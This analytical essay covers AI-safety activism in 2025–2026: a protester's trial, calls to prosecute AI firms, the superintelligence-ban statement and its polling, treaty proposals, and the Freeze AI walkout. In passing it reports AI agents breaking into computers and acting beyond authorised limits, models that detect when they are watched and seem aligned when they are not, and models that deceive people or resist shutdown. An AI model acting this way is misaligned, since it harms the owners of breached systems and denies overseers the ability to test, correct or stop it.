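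District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". In an article by Khan (2026), *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, the human rights group HRRC condemned the sentence as a threat to peaceful protest. Jailing a retired teacher for a sit-in may be harsh, but she was jailed for blocking a door and refusing to move, not for her opinion of OpenAI. The police had offered to let her say the same things on the pavement.

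The *Hsiung* ruling did leave protesters one narrower defence. The court reversed Hsiung's conviction for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the offences in Kaufmyn's case, because a jury should have heard his evidence that he honestly but wrongly believed necessity made his actions lawful. Such a belief can show that he lacked the required intent. Hsiung had obtained written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, but he still lost his appeal against the simpler charge of refusing to leave. Simpson, a lawyer who summarised the ruling in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, warns that an opinion written to produce the desired answer may not count as good faith. A protester who announces that she is ready to go to jail may also struggle to convince a jury that she thought she was acting legally.

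Other protesters have taken up the tactic for different reasons. On 10 August 2026, police arrested 13 students at OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Khan lists their concerns as jobs, water use, political influence and the power of large technology companies. Kaufmyn's reasons also went beyond extinction. Speaking from jail, she told Democracy Now! (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*) that AI was already costing people jobs, spreading surveillance and helping Israel to kill Palestinians in their homes. Harms that are already happening would more easily meet the requirement of an emergency, but chaining OpenAI's door would do little to stop them.

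### The demand to prosecute the companies

"I'm not the one who should be in jail," Kaufmyn said, according to ynet. Stop AI took up that idea in November 2026, when it demanded that prosecutors charge AI companies with computer crimes committed by their agents, AI systems that act on their own. The count of those crimes is the group's own claim. Getting into someone else's computer the way an agent does would probably be a crime for a person, but whether the agent's developer has committed a crime depends largely on what people at the company knew and intended.

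American computer crime laws mostly punish people who break into a system knowingly or intentionally. Connor Leahy, who now runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that AI systems were committing federal crimes "that, of course, their developers never intended". He meant this as a warning about losing control, but a defence lawyer would start with the same point. A company that ignored a serious risk of break-ins may have been reckless, which is not enough for an offence that requires intent.

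The argument for prosecution grows stronger with each incident. A developer can plausibly say that the first break-in surprised it. If it keeps running similar agents under similar conditions after several more, a prosecutor could argue that another was practically certain to follow, which is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of acting knowingly. The prosecutor would still have to prove what the company knew about a particular system, which the number of incidents alone cannot establish.

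Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the evidence. In a letter to Amodei on 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs of its incidents or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. A tally based on public disclosures could therefore miss incidents, and it could also include events that were not crimes. Prosecutors and regulators can demand more evidence. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena is not an accusation, but it is a sensible step before deciding whether to make one.

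### Violence and the language of killing

Stop AI calls itself non-violent, and Reichstadter told Levy that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes". The group's clearest connection to a threat of violence is Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old member who had spoken for it in interviews. Late in 2025, San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI, and he disappeared. Neither the warning nor his disappearance shows that he attacked anyone. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn begged him on camera to get in touch, saying that "we can all learn from our past mistakes".

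An hour after the Molotov attack on Altman's home in April 2026, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive. If the allegations are true, his motive is fairly clear, but sharing a campaign's beliefs is not the same as belonging to it or acting on its behalf.

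Two days after the firebomb, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people and later released them, and Fortune reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. Unless investigators establish a motive, the shooting can't be counted as an attack inspired by fear of AI.

Lehane, the OpenAI executive who blamed heated rhetoric for the attack, had a point when he said that such ideas "do have consequences". Most campaigners can convey the accusation without using the word "murderer". At Kaufmyn's press conference, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger was urging non-violent action, but a gun to the head is the standard example of a threat that justifies force in self-defence. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that chief executives know they are risking everyone's lives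 and go ahead "because they don't care". Together, the two statements give listeners who believe them a reason to hate particular people and to think that time is short.

Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that AI executives were spreading fear of extinction long before they asked everyone to calm down. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI cannot reasonably expect its critics to be quieter about extinction than its own chief executive has been. Fortune adds that anger at AI extends well beyond people who fear extinction, to those worried about jobs and the environment, so it would remain even if the campaigners fell silent.

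Campaigners also need to describe the danger to persuade governments to deal with it. A ban on saying anything that might provoke a violent person would prevent most serious warnings, including true ones. But campaigners can give the warning without calling anyone a murderer. Murder requires a death, and the deaths they fear most have not happened. They lose nothing by accusing developers only of recklessness, which does not require a death.

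More careful wording would not remove the problem, because "they are gambling with your children's lives" can enrage people too. Campaigners who speak this way have all the more reason to explain why violence would not help, and they can use the conditions for necessity to do so. Even a peaceful blockade can hardly meet those conditions, and a firebombing certainly cannot. An attack on one executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals. Lawful ways to oppose the companies remain open, and a firebomb puts people in immediate danger for no likely gain.

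## The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its second call for a halt. The first, the pause letter, had given critics almost two pages of claims to dispute. This time the institute asked people to sign a single 30-word sentence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was also "strong public buy-in".

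| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Exit condition | Unclear: either the date or confidence that the risks are manageable | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act | Nobody by name, though only governments can impose a prohibition |
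| Accused | Developers in an "out-of-control race" | Nobody in the sentence itself |

Targeting superintelligence made the demand look much smaller than the pause letter's. OpenAI could train any number of models stronger than GPT-4, provided none might turn out to be superintelligent. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the statement as a narrow request not to do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions. Thezvi signed the statement after declining to sign the pause letter.

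Stuart Russell, who signed both, denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (CBS News, *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*). That description is hard to reconcile with the statement's word "prohibition". A drug company may make and test a new compound before regulators approve it for sale, but the statement would forbid even developing superintelligence.

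### Where the accusation comes in

Someone could sign the sentence without blaming anyone. The companies appear in the paragraph above it, where the Future of Life Institute notes that building superintelligence within ten years is the "stated goal" of many leading developers and lists the concerns this has raised, from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

The words "stated goal" matter to the question of blame because a company that has announced it is trying to build superintelligence cannot later claim to have built it by accident. But the company can still say that it means to build it safely, so the announcement does not show disregard for the danger.

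The press release added an accusation that is not in the sentence thousands of people signed. Hardin, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote that technology companies were pursuing potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Reporters then attributed the accusation to the statement itself, so the signatories seemed to be making it. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, wrote in Fortune that "the letter" accuses companies of this, and CBS News described the letter as "squarely aimed at tech giants".

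Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, stated the complaint about consent most directly in the press release: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Like the pause letter's objection to "unelected tech leaders", this applies to careful companies as much as to careless ones. How a company would ask humanity is less clear, since it can't hold a referendum, but it can leave the decision to legislators and not lobby against them. The complaint is therefore strongest against companies that fight regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) alleges that many AI companies do, but gives no examples.

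Max Tegmark was gentler. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign, and said he empathised with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". CBS News reported that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" so thoroughly that the American government would intervene. He was still defending the companies, as he had in 2023, on the grounds that they were caught in a race, but it is difficult to stigmatise the race without also stigmatising the people in it.

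### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included the former US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

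Nolan counted more than 1,000 signatories on the morning of the launch, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 later that day. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives a total of almost 65,000 by the end of October. An undated version of the statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition. The latest figure, from a list of open letters that the institute updated some time after March 2026, is 134,015. The pause letter had reached 31,810, according to the institute's *Open Letters*.

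The institute checks email addresses, removes duplicates and has staff review the names, which should catch pranks like those of 2023. But signing takes only a minute, and the organisers cared at least as much about who signed as about how many did. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark said. CBS News reported that the organisers sought out Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. If the aim was to make the US government step in, professors' signatures would not be enough, and a list made up of Democrats might have done harm.

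The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that critics had long dismissed the idea of superintelligence for lack of mainstream support, and that the range of signatories showed that opinion was changing. That range answers the complaint that only a fringe is worried, but it is not evidence that the worry is correct, since signatories such as Prince Harry have no special knowledge of how neural networks behave.

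The signatories also differed in what they wanted. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was complaining about chatbots, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. He said that AI did not need to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies", and that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence.

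The alliance has held together better than its mixed motives might suggest. In March 2026, conservative, progressive and civil society groups launched a longer declaration of principles, announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). That September, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026).

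### What the poll asked

The institute released a poll with the statement. The poll served as evidence for Aguirre's complaint and as a first measure of public buy-in. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October by text message and through an online panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

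Respondents first received a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description listed abilities such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. It included the belief of many researchers that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, as well as proponents' expectations of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks".

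The 64 per cent in the headlines combines two groups of respondents, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Thirty per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent said that it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible", a position the institute presented as support for the status quo.

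That label is debatable. Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI because it also counted those who would leave development to normal business processes, and they could fairly claim to support the status quo too. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" counts these people, and everyone who was unsure, as opponents of the race.

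The 64 per cent also combines two groups that disagree about the statement itself. People who answered "never" want more than the statement calls for, because they would keep the prohibition even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. People who answered "only after confirmation" accept the principle of its first condition, but they may have been thinking of safety tests rather than a ban. Waiting for confirmation is hard to object to when the question omits the drawbacks of waiting and who would enforce it.

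In a separate set of questions, 73 per cent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. At least 37 per cent must therefore have supported both, although development cannot both continue slowly and stop immediately. These answers show a strong preference for caution over speed, but not which cautious policy people would choose if they had to pick one.

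Other polls have asked respondents to choose between positions. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI over either an outright ban or leaving the industry alone. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) presented 1,004 likely voters with pairs of opposing statements in February 2026, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Pairing statements stops people from agreeing with everything, but the result then depends on how attractive the alternative sounds. For example, the institute reported that voters rejected "fast-and-loose development", a label few people would support.

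The institute emphasized the finding that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent did not support superhuman AI, against 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had heard the warnings were likely to score well. The result differs when knowledge is measured by occupation, as 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

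### Two conditions without definitions

The statement does not specify who counts as a scientist, how many dissenters would break a consensus, or who would declare that one existed. Counting researchers at AI companies would give the companies' own employees a vote, but excluding them would leave out many of the people who know the systems best. The word "will" makes consensus harder to reach, because scientists would have to agree that the builders would in fact be careful, and not only that a safe method existed. The coalition of March 2026 seems to have relaxed this requirement. Its declaration, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, keeps both conditions but asks for a consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely.

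Public buy-in is no easier to define. It could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or the consent of people in every country that superintelligence would affect. If it meant the approval of two-thirds of Americans, the 30 per cent who said "never" would almost be enough to block it. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Most people accepted those technologies after using them for a while. A society can learn that way when it can survive its mistakes, but the signatories fear that it would not survive mistakes with superintelligence.

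Dean Ball, the statement's best-known critic, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). He argued that any detailed version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, preventing superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but the "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it.

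Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that the organisers included the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Ball's position makes more sense in administrative terms, since a ban that lasts until conditions are met requires somebody to judge the evidence and control the research in the meantime, whereas a permanent ban can remain a moral declaration.

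The essayist Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness as a first step. He argued that a general statement creates common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their view, and that detailed plans can come afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to calls for a ban on child labour, which reformers made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He was right about the most important difference, because inspectors can see children working in a factory, while a ban on superintelligence has to work before any superintelligence exists.

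Alexander and Tegmark showed that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has drafted the law. But because the law hadn't been drafted, the signatures can't count as support for any particular one.

Defenders also asked what Ball preferred. Thezvi complained that Ball and his allies offered only two options, a world authority with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as someone could build it, and did not explain why the second was better. Another defender, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power that much.

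### Designs for a prohibition

Scher and colleagues cite the statement and offer their draft treaty as an example of how such a prohibition could work. The treaty puts the duties mainly on states. Their intelligence agencies and police would have to find AI chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers, and inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips. Companies and researchers would have to obey the resulting limits, but each government would answer to the others for what happened on its territory.

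Instead of defining superintelligence, the draft sets a measurable limit on the computation used in training. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the draft would allow. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another model with that much computation.

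That is far from thezvi's narrow reading, in which a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect development for years if superintelligence is as distant as the statement's opponents believe. The two positions differ on how much warning there would be. Scher and colleagues think that AI able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months, so they want to stop well short of that point. If progress were slower and easier to see, a ban could wait until companies came much closer to superintelligence. Someone could hold either view and sign the statement, but a person who signed it on the narrow reading might well refuse to sign the treaty, as Ball predicted.

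They admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, and expose secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable.

They also take seriously the objection that a ban would favour less careful states. By their estimate, an American halt might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. The technology critic Tristan Harris, who signed the statement, answered sceptics by citing an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement shows that the two governments can agree about AI when both see the danger. But neither had to give up a profitable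 industry or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a treaty like this one.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would place the duties on companies instead. According to Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition for the bill, its supporters want to ban superintelligence outright, pause advanced AI development, harshly penalise companies that break the ban and push for a worldwide one. A new cabinet-level agency with a board of technical experts would police the companies. The pause would last until safety standards existed, according to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

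This second petition also responds to the objection that nobody can define superintelligence. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This argument justifies giving experts discretion, but it also means that a company might not know in advance whether its next model would be legal, so the agency would have to rule before training began.

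The March 2026 declaration suggests a way to make such rulings easier. It would forbid developers to design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A regulator could check a plan for some of these features before anyone built the system. But resistance to shutdown could emerge in training without anyone designing it, because developers do not choose everything a model learns.

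In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, proposed delaying superintelligence instead of prohibiting it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow research enough to postpone it to 2040. A fixed date is much easier to administer than a requirement for consensus, but superintelligence might be no safer by then.

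### The response from companies and Washington

None of the chief executives Tegmark wrote to appears among the signatories the institute publicised, but some of their staff signed, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. SpaceDaily reported that Sam Altman had said the month before the statement that superintelligence could arrive within five years, and the companies kept working towards it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they were evidently more willing to acknowledge the danger than to endorse a ban on superintelligence.

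The White House was openly hostile. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it would not have restricted ordinary AI. Transformer reported that a week before the launch, David Sacks, the administration's lead official on AI, had attacked an Anthropic executive for warning about AI's risks and accused the company of "fear-mongering". In December 2025 Trump signed an order limiting state regulation of AI. Krishnan was instrumental in drafting it, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

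The administration did become more willing to intervene. In Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interviewer told Krishnan that the government had temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and set up a voluntary review programme, then asked whether the administration had changed its mind about regulation. These measures governed who could use particular finished models but did not stop any company from training new ones.

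## The Freeze AI walkout of October 2026

Irreplaceable, a new American campaign group, called a national walkout for 20 October 2026, six weeks after AI researchers had begun a burst of public warnings. The group directly accused AI companies and took much of its evidence from people who worked for them. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, by contrast, did not require signatories to accuse anyone.

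### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

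Coxon blamed OpenAI and Anthropic differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. On this account, many people at OpenAI are closer to negligence and those at Anthropic are closer to recklessness, since they know the risk and run it anyway. Anthropic, though more thoughtful, would therefore be more to blame unless its reason for racing was good enough, and Coxon thought it was not. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course existed, and that nobody should launch such a gamble from "a private company's Slack".

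He was less gloomy about the alternatives than the most quoted lines suggest. He was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought agreements between American developers had become more feasible. He wrote that preventing a global race might take more, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

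Coxon also claimed that AI's builders sincerely thought it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives toned down their private fears for the press. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported the first claim. He replied that Coxon was "correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

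Hubinger used the word "correct", but he agreed only in part. He confirmed that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, but he did not say that the company was behaving irresponsibly, and "trying its best" suggests the opposite. His figure is a personal estimate covering ten years, while Coxon was writing about the few years left in the decade.

Stanciuc concludes that the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. This is a sympathetic version of the race defence, but it doesn't quite answer Coxon's complaint that his colleagues had accepted the race without first making sure there was no way out of it.

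On 10 September Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, posted, "i think ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the campaign page for the walkout, quotes the post. The quoted text gives no probability or date and does not accuse OpenAI of anything, and "we" could mean the company, the industry or everyone. Gao's job gives the opinion some weight, but the quotation includes no reasons for it.

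Other insiders did give reasons. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that models were becoming so good at recognising when people were watching them that tests would soon reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unconstrained. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," he wrote (quoted in Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). Bilal Chughtai, who had just left Google DeepMind, feared that humanity was running out of time but was optimistic that companies and policymakers could still end the race together.

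Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the statement most useful to an accuser, though Irreplaceable did not use it. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thought his own company's conduct would soon become irresponsible.

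### "In their own words"

Irreplaceable put seven quotations on its campaign page under the heading "In their own words…". Five came from people who worked, or had recently worked, at Anthropic or OpenAI. For four of them, the missing context matters:

| Speaker | What Irreplaceable quoted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | That AI could kill all humans, with odds above 10 per cent | That Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for superintelligence |
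| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | That neither company was acting responsibly | His explanation of Anthropic's motives and his optimism about agreements |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | That "we must slow the pace" of improvement | How he proposed to do it |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | The first of "two ways AI progress could go very badly", losing control to AI | The second way |

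The organisers cut Hubinger's defence of his employer from his post, which makes Anthropic look worse. But they also cut his admission that the company had no plan, which was probably the most damaging thing he wrote. A campaigner trying to mislead readers would hardly have left that out, so the organisers more likely wanted something short.

The other two quotations came from senators. Chris Murphy of Connecticut described companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first", and Bernie Sanders of Vermont called it irresponsible "for society to allow them" to continue. Neither man builds AI, so their statements are not evidence of what developers know. Sanders also put some of the blame on the rest of society.

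Further down the page, Irreplaceable summed up the quotes: "The people building AI say it could kill us all." Hubinger and Gao did say that, but Altman's quoted words were about losing control of the future, not death, and Amodei only called for slower progress.

Irreplaceable went much further in its founding statement, writing that technology executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine — and that they don't care". None of the seven quotations shows anyone admitting that they don't care, and people who are indifferent to a danger do not usually warn millions of strangers about it. The campaign does not need the claim either, because someone can feel terrible about a risk and still be reckless for taking it.

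The organisers also relied on the word of an industry they told people not to trust, which is less awkward than it sounds. Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by a digital rights group, combines the two attitudes in its title. People often believe an admission because it hurts the person making it. Talk of doom may sometimes work as advertising, as critics of the pause letter complained, but it is hard to see how a company preparing to sell shares to the public benefits from its head of alignment science announcing that it has no plan for the problem.

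The quotations are better evidence about individuals than about companies. Hubinger's 10 per cent is not Anthropic's official estimate, and neither he nor Gao decides what their employers train next. But the executives who do decide can't plausibly claim ignorance later, because their own specialists have given these warnings in public.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). By 16 October it listed 22 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Women's March and the consumer watchdog Public Citizen. Only a few partners, such as Evitable, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, were set up to deal with AI.

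The campaign's model was the American movement to freeze the nuclear arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) describes how quickly the idea spread. Local activists put it on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, where 59 per cent of voters approved it even though Ronald Reagan carried the same districts. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York.

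Irreplaceable wrote that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This order of events suggests that the march caused the retreat, but neither government adopted the freeze, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not sign their treaty on medium-range missiles until 1987. The movement may well have made that treaty easier to sign. Critics thought the freeze itself was a bad idea. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that it was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

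The comparison has a more practical weakness, which is that the walkout's demand, unlike Forsberg's, was one-sided. Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop together, and she believed this was part of the plan's appeal because the public disliked one-sided measures. The walkout demanded a "national freeze on AI development" and more public participation in decisions about the technology, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). A national freeze invites the answer that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave on the day Coxon resigned: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was making the race defence for a whole country, and Forsberg had designed her proposal to rule out that objection.

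Humans in Control, one of the partners, was closer to Forsberg's approach. It describes its ultimate aim as a verifiable international agreement between governments not to build AI that people cannot control (Humans in Control, 2026). Stop the AI Race instead demanded that the head of every major AI laboratory promise to pause if all the others credibly did. A person who joined the walkout could therefore have been supporting any of three different plans.

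The proposed freeze was effectively a moratorium. KQED reported that the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on how companies develop and use AI. Neither news report mentions a ceiling on computing power, a list of exempt systems or a test for when the freeze should end. Forsberg's call for a nuclear freeze was also simple, but a government knows whether it has tested a bomb, whereas "AI development" could mean anything from training the next GPT to improving a weather forecast.

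The slogan was "Freeze AI Now", but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. The organisers intended to recruit supporters in 2026, agree a shared agenda with other groups in 2027, press candidates during the 2028 elections, and push a new president and Congress to pass a law in 2029. That timetable is realistic for changing federal law, but it fits badly with Coxon's warning that AI's builders feared it could kill everyone by about the time the rules would take effect.

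### Who turned out

On 20 October about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Bayview district. KQED reported that they joined activists across 50 American cities and college campuses, including in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. Dozens of students took part at SUNY Purchase in New York state, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

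According to a report published two days before the walkout, the organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other universities to gather outside the State House in Boston. Four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable's list had 22 sites, 19 of them campuses, and every one was still marked "details coming soon".

The local reports do not give a national total, but a few dozen people at each of 50 sites would be one or two thousand, far fewer than marched to Central Park in 1982. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nuclear freeze movement had more than two years between Forsberg's call and that march, while Irreplaceable had about two months. Still, two dozen people protesting at OpenAI's door put little direct pressure on the company, and the organisers were far from the "millions of people" they hoped to bring into the fight.

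### Extinction, jobs and water

The protesters outside OpenAI carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The mix of grievances was deliberate. On the campaign page, Irreplaceable refused to sacrifice careers, backyards, privacy or lives "for the sake of AI profit", and accused the companies of already stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities. In its plan, it said it hoped to organise anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI was doing to children.

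Present harms are easier to demonstrate than predicted ones. The pause letter of 2023 suffered because it warned mostly of harms that had yet to happen, whereas a family can show a neighbour its electricity bill. Present harms also bring in people who would never march about superintelligence. Students who protested at OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, in an action involving the Sunrise Movement, told Common Dreams (2026) that their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water.

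But the grievances need different remedies, and a freeze on training more capable models would deal with some much better than others.

| Grievance | What a training freeze would do |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Remove the main source of the danger while it held, if other countries froze too |
| Lost jobs | Protect work that current models cannot do, but not work they can |
| Data centres | Reduce the need for new ones, but leave existing ones running |
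| Surveillance | Very little, because current models are good enough for it |

Evidence for one complaint against an AI company is not evidence for another. A company could power its data centres cleanly, pay for the work it used and still train a system that nobody could control, or put thousands of people out of work despite being extremely careful about superintelligence. Running the complaints together in one list makes it easy for a company to answer the weakest and ignore the rest.

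Some supporters of a pause dislike the mixture for this reason. In July the novelist Robin Sloan joined Stop the AI Race's march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the "elegance" of the march's single demand and wrote that he would have stayed away from one about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'".

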